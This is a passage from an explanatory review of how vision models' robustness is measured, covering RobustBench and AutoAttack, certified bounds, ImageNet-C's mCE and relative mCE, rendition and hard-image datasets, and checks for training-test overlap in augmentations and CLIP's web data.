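RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its adversarial rankings and accepts only models on which Croce and colleagues expect the attack to work well. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, always give the same output for the same image, and not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Each rule excludes a kind of defence that tends to defeat gradient attacks without making the model much more robust. The team also requires a public paper and, except for temporary entries, a copy of the trained model, so that they can repeat the evaluation.

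As a further safeguard, the software compares the attacks with each other. Attacks that use the gradient have more information than those that don't, so they should normally do better. If Square Attack, which doesn't use the gradient, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, the software warns that the result may be unreliable. Outside researchers can then submit attacks designed for that model, and the leaderboard lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

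These rules make the scores more trustworthy but exclude defences that use randomness, even sound ones. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax the rules once someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

### Certified lower bounds

An attack that finds a harmful change proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the image is robust. Certification does this by proving mathematically that no permitted change alters the classifier's answer. For the linear classifier above, the worst permitted change lowers the margin by 0.96, so a dog photograph with a margin of 1.2 keeps a margin of at least 0.24 and its label stays the same.

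Deep networks are harder to certify. A simple method calculates the range of values that each unit in the first layer could take over all permitted images, then uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's, and so on up to the class scores. If the lowest score in the range for "dog" is above the highest score in the range for every other label, the image is certified. But the ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose two units always hold the same value, between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the two ranges separately and gets a range from −2 to 2. The method therefore fails to certify many images that are in fact robust.

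The share of images that are both correctly labelled and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one classifier of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an upper bound of 93.96% from AutoAttack, both at an L-infinity limit of 0.3. The true figure therefore lies within a range of 0.64 points. The bounds are this close because the model's developers trained it for certification. Croce and colleagues note that the certified figure is often far too low for other models, which is why RobustBench leaves it out. Certificates also depend on the correctness of the software that issues them. He and colleagues found bugs in three established verification programs, according to Talluri's review.

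### Current scores and their cost

Scores on the main CIFAR-10 test have risen. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reproduces the leaderboard from June 2021, when the top model had 66.56% robust accuracy and 92.23% clean accuracy. Bunzel lists a score of 75.28% for a model that Amini and colleagues published in 2024. The newest model on RobustBench at the time of Bunzel's study was also from 2024.

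Bunzel mainly examined how much clean accuracy robust models lose. The study compares each of 186 robust models from four RobustBench rankings with ordinary models that had no adversarial training. One comparison uses the best ordinary model on the same dataset, and another uses an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. The second comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Losses are in percentage points.

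| Test | Robust models | Top model, clean | Top model, robust | Mean loss against similar architecture | Mean loss against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

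CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into 100 classes, and the loss on CIFAR-100 is more than twice as large. The figures for similar architectures are approximate because Bunzel could find an exact match for only 90 models. For exact matches alone, the mean losses range from 4.04 points on the L2 test to 13.96 on CIFAR-100. Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. One caption lists every robust CIFAR-10 model in the L-infinity ranking at 64% clean accuracy or lower, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%.

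On average, adversarially trained models do better on altered photographs and worse on ordinary ones. This loss complicates any claim about concepts, because ordinary photographs are the easiest part of the boundary claim. Gulliksen checked coaching by looking at whether schoolwork improved along with the test score, and robust accuracy needs a similar check. Reports of robust accuracy should therefore always include clean accuracy.

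### The dispute over AutoAttack as a benchmark

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the standard test is unrealistically strong, because an attack of 8/255 leaves such obvious traces that a simple detector would stop it in practice. They trained a detector on the frequencies in an image (how much coarse and fine pattern it contains) and counted an attack as successful only if it both misled the classifier and escaped the detector.

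On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled an undefended network on every image, but its success rate fell to zero because the best detector that used only the images detected all of the attacks. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two older attacks that look for the smallest change that causes an error, also fooled the network on every image, and they still succeeded on 53.33% and 42.67% of images, respectively, after detection. Reducing AutoAttack's epsilon to 1/255 made it harder to detect, but it then fooled the network on only 56.39% of images and escaped detection on 14.85%.

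Lorenz and colleagues also object that results on small CIFAR-10 images may not carry over to practical applications. On ImageNet pictures 32 pixels wide, AutoAttack succeeded against the detector on 11.00% of images, compared with 4.33% at 64 pixels and 0.67% at 128. DeepFool succeeded on about half the images at every size.

These experiments support using a detector more strongly than they discredit the benchmark. AutoAttack was not designed to evade detection, and an attacker who knew about the detector could search for changes that mislead both it and the classifier. The experiments also used undefended networks, whereas RobustBench ranks defended ones. Whether software can detect the alteration hardly matters for judging whether a model has learned a concept, because if people still see a dog, a model that has learned the category should still classify the image as one. Lorenz and colleagues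 also suggest that AutoAttack pushes images "beyond reasonable class boundaries", which would undermine the test if true, but their evidence comes from a detector, and they did not ask people what the images showed.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

A model's score under one threat model is a poor guide to its score under another. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models, nearly all trained to resist some kind of small change, against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included changes under three norms, as well as remapping colours, moving pixels slightly, warping the image elastically, and altering its compressed JPEG form.

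Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues divided each model's accuracy under each attack by that of a reference network trained against that attack, and multiplied by 100. If the reference network scores 50% and a model scores 34%, the model's ratio is 68. The best average ratio over all attacks was 67.76. When they scored each model by its worst attack, the best ratio was 3.30. Since no reference network can exceed 100% accuracy, every model was at most 3.3% accurate under its worst attack, while random guessing among ten classes gives 10%.

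Part of this collapse comes from the strength of the attacks rather than their type. The L2 attacks, for instance, went up to a limit of 2.5, five times the usual 0.5. But attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest even when averaged over all strengths. The best ratio any model achieved was 38.48 for the rubber-sheet warp and 50.35 for small shifts of position. In a separate experiment, longer adversarial training on one kind of change raised the average ratio but lowered the worst one, and the team traced the decline to the rubber-sheet warp.

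A person who recognises a dog in a slightly noisy picture also recognises it when the picture is slightly warped, because neither change affects the features that make it look like a dog. If adversarial training taught models to use those features, training them to resist noise should also give them much of the resistance to warping. The results fit better with the view that models mainly learn to tolerate the changes they were trained on.

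### What the score covers

Robust accuracy of 75.28% means that the classifier labelled about three quarters of the test photographs correctly and four attacks failed to change those labels by shifting each pixel value up to eight steps. This is evidence that its answers are stable in a small neighbourhood of those photographs, under one definition of small. Each neighbourhood contains an enormous number of images, but they all look like the same photograph. If the original shows a dog, a second photograph of that dog with its head turned falls outside the neighbourhood, although the boundary claim covers both.

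There is some evidence that robust models perform differently from others outside these neighbourhoods, better in some ways and worse in others. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy also tended to label more images correctly in new collections with the same ten classes. Many of those models also had higher clean accuracy, which alone could explain the result. If a model has learned a concept such as "dog" well, it should be easier to tell from its confidence that an image belongs to none of its classes, such as a photograph of a house number or a plain texture, but most forms of L-infinity training made this harder.

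An average over ten classes can also hide large differences between them. In the same study, "deer" lost far more accuracy than other classes under L-infinity attacks but not under L2 attacks. A claim about the concept "dog" requires the score on CIFAR-10's 1,000 test images of dogs.

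## Building and scoring a corruption suite

A corruption score depends on which kinds of damage the suite's builders include, how strong they make them and how they average the results. A weak attack can't inflate the score, because a corruption test involves no attack. ImageNet-C, a standard suite for ImageNet classifiers, shows how much the builders' choices matter.

### The images in ImageNet-C

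Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 types of corruption in four groups. They ran each program at five levels of severity on the ImageNet validation images, the 50,000 labelled photographs that researchers normally use for testing. That makes 75 altered copies of every photograph, or 3.75 million images.

| Group | Types in the main suite | Extra type for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
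| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Most corruption types imitate something that happens to cameras or files. Gaussian noise appears in dim light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost imitates ice crystals on a lens. Elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. The programs add random variation where possible, so each photograph has its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so images in the noise test also have slight compression damage.

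Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 main corruption types and ask anyone who does so to disclose it. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and provide four extra types so that developers can tune a model without using the main ones. They also released versions for smaller images, including CIFAR-10-C. In an earlier draft, however, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), they had warned that results on 32 × 32 pixel images do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

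### How the severities were chosen

Hendrycks and Dietterich give no rule for setting the severities. They show examples and describe the range as "negligible to pulverizing", but report no test of whether people can still recognise the objects at the highest level. *SwordBench* (2026), a study of how networks represent images, leaves out severity 5, which makes up a fifth of ImageNet-C, because the damage often hides the object. If nobody can see the object, a wrong answer is no evidence against the boundary claim.

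The severity levels from 1 to 5 also have no common meaning. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker and colleagues compared altered images with their originals on three standard measures of image difference. The steps between ImageNet-C's levels were uneven, and for some corruption types the measured damage did not grow steadily. Severity 3 can mean quite different amounts of damage for two corruptions, or even for two implementations of Gaussian blur.

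Matching corruptions on a measure such as contrast would not make them equally hard. *AegisBench* (2026), a suite for finding people in aerial photographs, includes smoke haze and dust haze that reduce contrast to almost the same value at the highest severity (0.0475 and 0.0489). A detector found 39.1% of the people under one and 5.8% under the other. The suite's severity levels were chosen to run from mild to severe and were not fitted to real incidents.

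ImageNet-C has a similar limit because it gives all 15 corruption types equal weight. In the corruption robustness formula from the first section, Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the average over $C$ to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world. Equal weights would do this only if all 15 types were equally common.

### Corruption error and mCE

Let $\bar E_c(f)$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities. The corruption error (CE) divides this average by AlexNet's:

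$$\text{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar E_c(f)}{\bar E_c(\text{AlexNet})}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, so on average it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's because some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise but only 56.5% under brightness changes. The baseline determines how much each corruption counts, which can change the ranking, although they say that any baseline would do. Suppose one model has error rates of 40% for brightness and 80% for impulse noise, and another has 50% and 69%. The second has the lower average error, 59.5% against 60%, but dividing by AlexNet's errors puts the first ahead, with an mCE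 of 79% against 82%.

mCE figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers divide by the same baseline model's errors. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, uses CLIP as the baseline, so its figures are not on the ImageNet-C scale.

### Why relative mCE can reverse the ranking

A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any image. Relative corruption error subtracts the clean error first, to measure how much accuracy the damage costs:

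$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar E_c(f) - E_{\text{clean}}(f)}{\bar E_c(\text{AlexNet}) - E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

Relative mCE is the average relative corruption error over the 15 corruption types. The two measures can disagree, as they do for ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50 on elastic transformation and pixelation. The errors below are averages over the five severities. The ResNet errors are the published, rounded corruption errors multiplied by AlexNet's error rates.

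| Model | Clean error | Elastic error | Pixelation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 64.6% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 58.1% | 57.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 54.9% | 55.3% |

ResNet-18 has corruption errors of 58.1/64.6 = 90% and 57.4/71.8 = 80%, so its mCE over these two types is 85%. ResNet-50 has errors of 85% and 77%, for a better mCE of 81%.

For the relative measure, AlexNet's error rises by 21.1 points under elastic transformation and 28.3 under pixelation. ResNet-18's rises by 27.9 and 27.2 points, which are 132% and 96% of AlexNet's increases and average to a relative mCE of 114%. ResNet-50's rises by 31.0 and 31.4 points, or 147% and 111%, which average to 129%, so ResNet-18 now ranks ahead.

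The order changes because ResNet-50's advantage over ResNet-18 is larger on clean images than on corrupted ones. Its error is 6.3 points lower on clean images but only 3.2 and 2.1 points lower under the two corruptions. It therefore loses more accuracy when images are corrupted, even though it is more accurate in every column of the table.

The error rate on corrupted images matters more for the boundary claim than the accuracy lost to corruption, because a dog that the model misses in fog counts against the claim even if the model also missed it in clear weather. Relative mCE can also give a bad classifier a good score. A classifier that labels every image "goldfish" has an error rate of 99.9% with or without corruption, so its relative mCE is a perfect zero.

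### Testing for flickering answers

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, to test whether a model's answers stay the same when an image changes slightly. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph might slide sideways one pixel at a time, or gradually tilt or brighten. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs on which the model's answer changes. For noise, the test compares each frame with the clean image instead. Dividing the model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate, and averaging over ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate (mFR).

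ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time as the image was gradually rescaled, even though the rescaling was not adversarial. The flip rate does not measure whether predictions are correct, so it can rank models differently from mCE. VGG-19, an older network, has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9% against 84.7%) but a better mFR (66.9% against 72.8%).

### From AlexNet to current models

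In the 2019 paper's best-known result, mCE fell from 100% for AlexNet (2012) to 76.7% for ResNet-50, but relative mCE was 105.0% for ResNet-50 and reached 123.3% for one network in between. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed" and that higher overall accuracy explained most of the improvement on corrupted images.

This conclusion depends on measuring robustness by the percentage points lost. Their tables imply that corruption lowers AlexNet's accuracy by about 35 points on average, from 56.5% to 21%, and ResNet-50's by about 37 points, from 76.1% to 39%. But ResNet-50 keeps about half of its clean accuracy and AlexNet only 37%, so robustness had improved considerably if it is measured by the share of accuracy kept.

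That finding no longer holds. A larger network in the same paper, ResNeXt-101, already had a relative mCE of 80.1%. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, then trained a ResNet-50 on images distorted in two ways. AugMix combines simple operations such as shifting the image and reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment passes the image through a second network whose internal workings the researchers have scrambled. On the Hendrycks and Dietterich leaderboard for ResNet-50 models, the model trained with both methods has an mCE of 53.6%. Its clean error, 24.2%, is slightly worse than the ordinary ResNet-50's, so better accuracy on clean images can't explain the gain.

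Much larger networks have since achieved lower mCEs. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6% for a network of the same name, which was trained on unlabeled images and combined with a simple classifier trained on ImageNet. That corresponds to an average error of roughly 15% on corrupted images, only a few points above its clean error of 11.6%. The comparison with 2019 is loose because this network used images of 512 × 512 pixels instead of 224 × 224. Large training collections may also contain similar corruptions, which is one reason for newer suites with less familiar ones, such as ImageNet-C-bar and LAION-C.

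### Counting one ability several times

Three of the 15 types are noise and four are blur. If a model that copes with one kind of noise usually copes with the others, the suite counts the same ability three times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, tested this by training three copies of a network. One copy saw only clean images, the second also saw images with corruption $c_1$, and the third also saw images with corruption $c_2$. The robustness score $R$ is a network's accuracy under a corruption divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is

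$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the networks trained with each corruption and "std" is the one trained on clean images. The first fraction is the benefit on $c_2$ of training on $c_1$, as a share of the benefit of training on $c_2$ itself. The second is the same in the other direction. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.7. A score of 1 means complete overlap, and 0 means that training on one corruption does not help with the other.

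Laugros and colleagues calculated this overlap for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet classes and two network designs, which gave very similar results. The noises overlapped strongly with one another. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine detail, also overlapped significantly. This is consistent with earlier work on image frequencies.

They then split the suite into the eight types that overlapped most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. The table gives mean corruption errors for an ordinary ResNet-50 and four versions trained to be more robust. Stylized ImageNet adds photographs repainted in the style of artworks, and ANT adds noise that makes the network more likely to misclassify images. The last two columns are for corruptions outside the suite. "Border" covers the edges of the image with a single shade, and "obstruction"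 covers a square somewhere inside it.

| Model | Eight overlapping types | Other seven types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

Every method helped more with the eight overlapping types, and the difference was largest for ANT, which improved by 21 points on those and by 5 on the rest. This difference can decide how methods rank. Over all 15 types, ANT beats AugMix, with scores of about 64 to 66. If the eight overlapping types counted as a single corruption, AugMix would win, 65 to 67. That weighting is extreme, since the eight do not overlap completely, but it shows how much ANT's lead depends on the number of noises and blurs in the suite.

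Whether the suite is unbalanced depends on its purpose. Laugros and colleagues consider resistance to several blurs no more valuable than resistance to changes in lighting, but the maker of a camera that often shakes could reasonably give blur more weight. Seven tests of noise and blur provide much less evidence about whether a classifier has learned a concept than seven unrelated tests would.

The border and obstruction results are a more serious problem. Neither corruption overlapped with anything in ImageNet-C, and three of the four robust models did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both. People can usually recognise a dog with part of its body hidden, so a model can have a better mCE and still match human judgement less well on such images.

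### What an average over types hides

Even without overlap, a single average can hide opposite effects. Hendrycks and Dietterich removed noise from images before passing them to ResNet-50, and the mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that the noise filter also blurred fine detail in images with other corruptions, which cancelled out the benefit on noisy ones. SqueezeNet, a small network, has an mCE of 104.4%, close to AlexNet's, but its corruption error for JPEG compression is 134%.

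Averaging over severities also hides differences. A model with error rates of 10%, 10%, 10%, 60% and 60% at the five levels gets the same corruption error as one with 30% at every level, even though the first makes few errors under mild corruption and its error rate jumps at the fourth level.

ImageNet labels dogs by breed, such as Norwich terrier and Norfolk terrier, and has no general "dog" class. A model that confuses these two terriers in a blurred photograph makes an error on ImageNet-C, even though it may still recognize the animal as a dog. To test the concept "dog", a researcher would have to group the breeds and count only confusions with non-dog classes as errors.

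### Changes that leave a dog a dog

The simulated damage seems to be a reasonable stand-in for real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. They took this as support for the whole suite, but the photographs test only blur.

Content validity requires more, because people recognise a dog despite many changes unrelated to image quality. The dog can lie on its back, face away from the camera, stand in a kitchen or appear in a cartoon. ImageNet-C does not test any of these changes separately. Each of its images is a damaged copy of an existing photograph, with the same dog, pose and background, so a model that relies on grass to identify dogs can often still detect the grass. Three other datasets test some of these changes.

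ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The original ImageNet excluded such pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr for terms such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid workers to pick out the correct images, and had graduate students check the result. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary images from these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Training with both AugMix and DeepAugment reduced the error rate on renditions to 53.2%.

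An adversarially trained model had a smaller gap between the two error rates than the ordinary model (43.5 points versus 56.0), but only because it got 25.1% of ordinary images wrong. It also got more renditions wrong than the ordinary model, at 68.6%. Relative mCE can mislead in the same way.

ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 drawings covering all 1,000 classes. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes it as a subset of ImageNet-R in terms of content. ImageNet-R includes many of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings, though Hendrycks and colleagues left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class. Because of this overlap, good results on both datasets are not two independent pieces of evidence.

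ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that are difficult for classifiers. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that it has 7,500 images from 200 classes. Its makers selected images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that many show partly hidden objects or unusual angles and positions. This brings the test closer to the dog on its back, but because of how the images were selected, a ResNet-50 scores lower than it would on a random sample of difficult photographs. Training on varied distortions helped on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R but usually gave little benefit on ImageNet-A.

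Recent networks also rank differently on these datasets. All four in the table come from the DINOv3 comparison. SigLIP 2 and PEcore learned from images with accompanying text, and the other two learned from images alone.

| Network | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 19.6% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% |
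| PEcore | 22.7% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% |
| DINOv2 | 24.1% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | 30.0% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.6% |

SigLIP 2 is last on corruptions but shares first place on renditions, where it beats DINOv2 by 11 points, so a low mCE is not a substitute for a test with drawings. A high score on drawings also doesn't always mean that a model has extended its concept from photographs to a new style. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on about a billion Instagram pictures cut one network's ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram has many artistic renditions, so the network may have seen similar styles in training.

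The suite also omits unfamiliar dog breeds. In their 2018 draft, Hendrycks and Dietterich trained a network to assign CIFAR-100 images to 20 broad categories, but withheld some of the subtypes in each. Its error rate averaged 13.2% on the subtypes it had seen and 59.7% on the withheld ones. A model with a similar weakness could do well on damaged photographs of familiar breeds and still fail to recognise a new breed as a dog.

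The clearest evidence on viewpoint comes from tests on fashion photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on these photographs, then changed one property at a time, such as the viewpoint, the zoom or how much of the garment was hidden. The standard ResNet-50's score fell from 77.6 to an average of 55.1 across these changes, and none of the alternatives raised that average above 58.3. ImageNet-A can't isolate the effect of a single property on recognizing dogs, because its photographs differ in pose, background and lighting at once.

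## Checking whether a model has already seen the corruptions

A model may score well on foggy images simply because it was trained on foggy images. A corruption score is therefore evidence of generalisation (success on images unlike the training images) only if the corruption is new to the model.

A model's training data can include images similar to the corrupted test images for two reasons. Developers often alter training images, a practice called data augmentation, and some of these alterations resemble the test corruptions. Developers also train on huge collections of web images, which include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures.

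### Augmentations that look like the test

Researchers usually leave the exact test corruptions out of their augmentations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie showed that this precaution may not be enough in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021). They trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations, none of them motion blur, and then tested the networks on motion blur. Networks trained with geometric changes, such as shifting the image, did much better than a network trained on clean images, while colour changes gave no benefit. The training program overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid copies of a shifted image look much like motion blur.

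To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a network trained without any of the augmentations under study. They recorded how an alteration $t$ changes the values $\hat f$ in the network's last hidden layer, and averaged the change over a sample of images:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

They then drew a large set $A$ of random alterations from the augmentation scheme and found the one closest to the average effect of the corruption $c$. The distance between them is the minimal sample distance:

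$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

Suppose the hidden layer had only two values, and motion blur changed them by (4, 0) on average. If an augmentation scheme changes half the images by (4, 1) and the other half by (−4, 1), its average change is (0, 1), which is 4.1 away from motion blur's. The minimal sample distance is 1, measured from the samples at (4, 1).

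Mintun and colleagues measured distance to the nearest training sample because a few similar training images can be enough to keep the error rate low. In one experiment, they trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, then tested them on impulse noise. The distance between averages grew steadily as the share of impulse noise in training fell, but the error rate stayed low until that share was almost zero.

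One study calculated the distance between each corruption in CIFAR-10-C and 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, classifiers trained with schemes closer to the corruption tended to make fewer errors on it, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

### Smaller gains on ImageNet-C-bar

If augmentations help mainly because they resemble the test corruptions, they should help less on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least like ImageNet-C by their feature measure. The new suite, ImageNet-C-bar, includes sparkles, wave patterns, and a checkerboard that hides parts of the image. Before looking at how any augmentation method performed, they set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would perform about equally well on both suites.

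The table gives plain average error rates, not mCE. AutoAugment applies combinations of standard image edits, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches. The previous section describes the other methods. The gains are percentage-point reductions in error compared with the ordinary network.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
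|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new suite AugMix's gain is almost five times Patch Gaussian's. AugMix uses a broader mix of alterations, so it is more likely to include something similar to a new corruption.

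The new suite does not seem harder for robust networks in general. Of five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation, three made fewer errors on it than on ImageNet-C and two made slightly more. But resemblance between the training images and the test corruptions may not explain every loss. Stylized ImageNet looks unlike any of the corruptions in either suite, yet the gain from training on it shrank by two thirds on the new one.

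An average over the new suite can also hide large differences between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error rate by 31 points on one wave pattern but by only about two on "inverse sparkles". If the average left out the checkerboard and one kind of noise, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would do almost no better than ordinary training.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant way to improve corruption robustness, so a similar check is useful for current models. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning are unsuitable for this check because, according to Mintun and colleagues, they are too similar to the main fifteen.

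### Removing similar images from CLIP's training data

Web-scale training data raise the same problem, but nobody chose which alterations they contain, so there is no list to check. The image-and-text network CLIP scores far higher on drawings than networks trained on ImageNet. An open version of CLIP was trained on LAION-400M, about 400 million captioned images from the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether similar drawings in LAION-400M explain the difference.

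There were good reasons to suspect that CLIP had seen some of the test images during training. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches without a close match in the training data and up to 69% on sketches with duplicates there.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed redundant pictures from the collection, leaving about 200 million, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every web image that was more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's. They then retrained CLIP on it from scratch.

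Removing similar images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.21% to 44.78%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14%, so CLIP's advantage shrank from roughly 36 points to 31, and about 85% of it remained. A separate removal for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that test from 72.9% to 69.48%.

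This rules out close copies as the main explanation, but the training data still contained many drawings. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure removed very similar dog sketches but kept most sketches of cats and chairs. In a follow-up experiment, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of the images in a set filtered against six benchmarks at once were still drawings, paintings or other renditions.

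This time the researchers removed the whole style from the training data. People labelled thousands of images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and the researchers used these labels to train a classifier to sort the rest. They kept only the images it classified as natural with high confidence, about 57 million, and trained CLIP on them. For comparison, they trained another CLIP model on a random sample of the same size from the unfiltered collection. They also cleaned the test sets by removing images that belonged to the wrong group.

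| Training data | Accuracy on natural test images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 57 million random images | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |

Networks trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions, though slightly more accurate on natural images. Much of CLIP's success with drawings therefore depended on having seen drawings, though not necessarily of the same objects. The networks also learned something from photographs that helped with renditions, since networks trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

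Neither experiment removed blurred or noisy images, so they don't show how much of CLIP's ImageNet-C score comes from familiarity with the corruptions. But they do show that removing foggy photographs of dogs from the training data would not be a proper test if foggy photographs of everything else remained.

### LAION-C and the case for its novelty

Cleaning hundreds of millions of images and retraining a large network is expensive. Another option is to invent corruptions that are unlikely to be in the training data at all. ImageNet-C is still in use for models trained on web data, for example in *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026). Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that its corruptions are no longer new to such models, and offer six artificial distortions as a replacement:

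- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

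Each distortion has five intensity levels. Li and colleagues applied the distortions to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad classes, giving 131,040 images. One class is "dog", so confusing two breeds does not count as an error. The researchers tested 58 vision models on the images, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of them.

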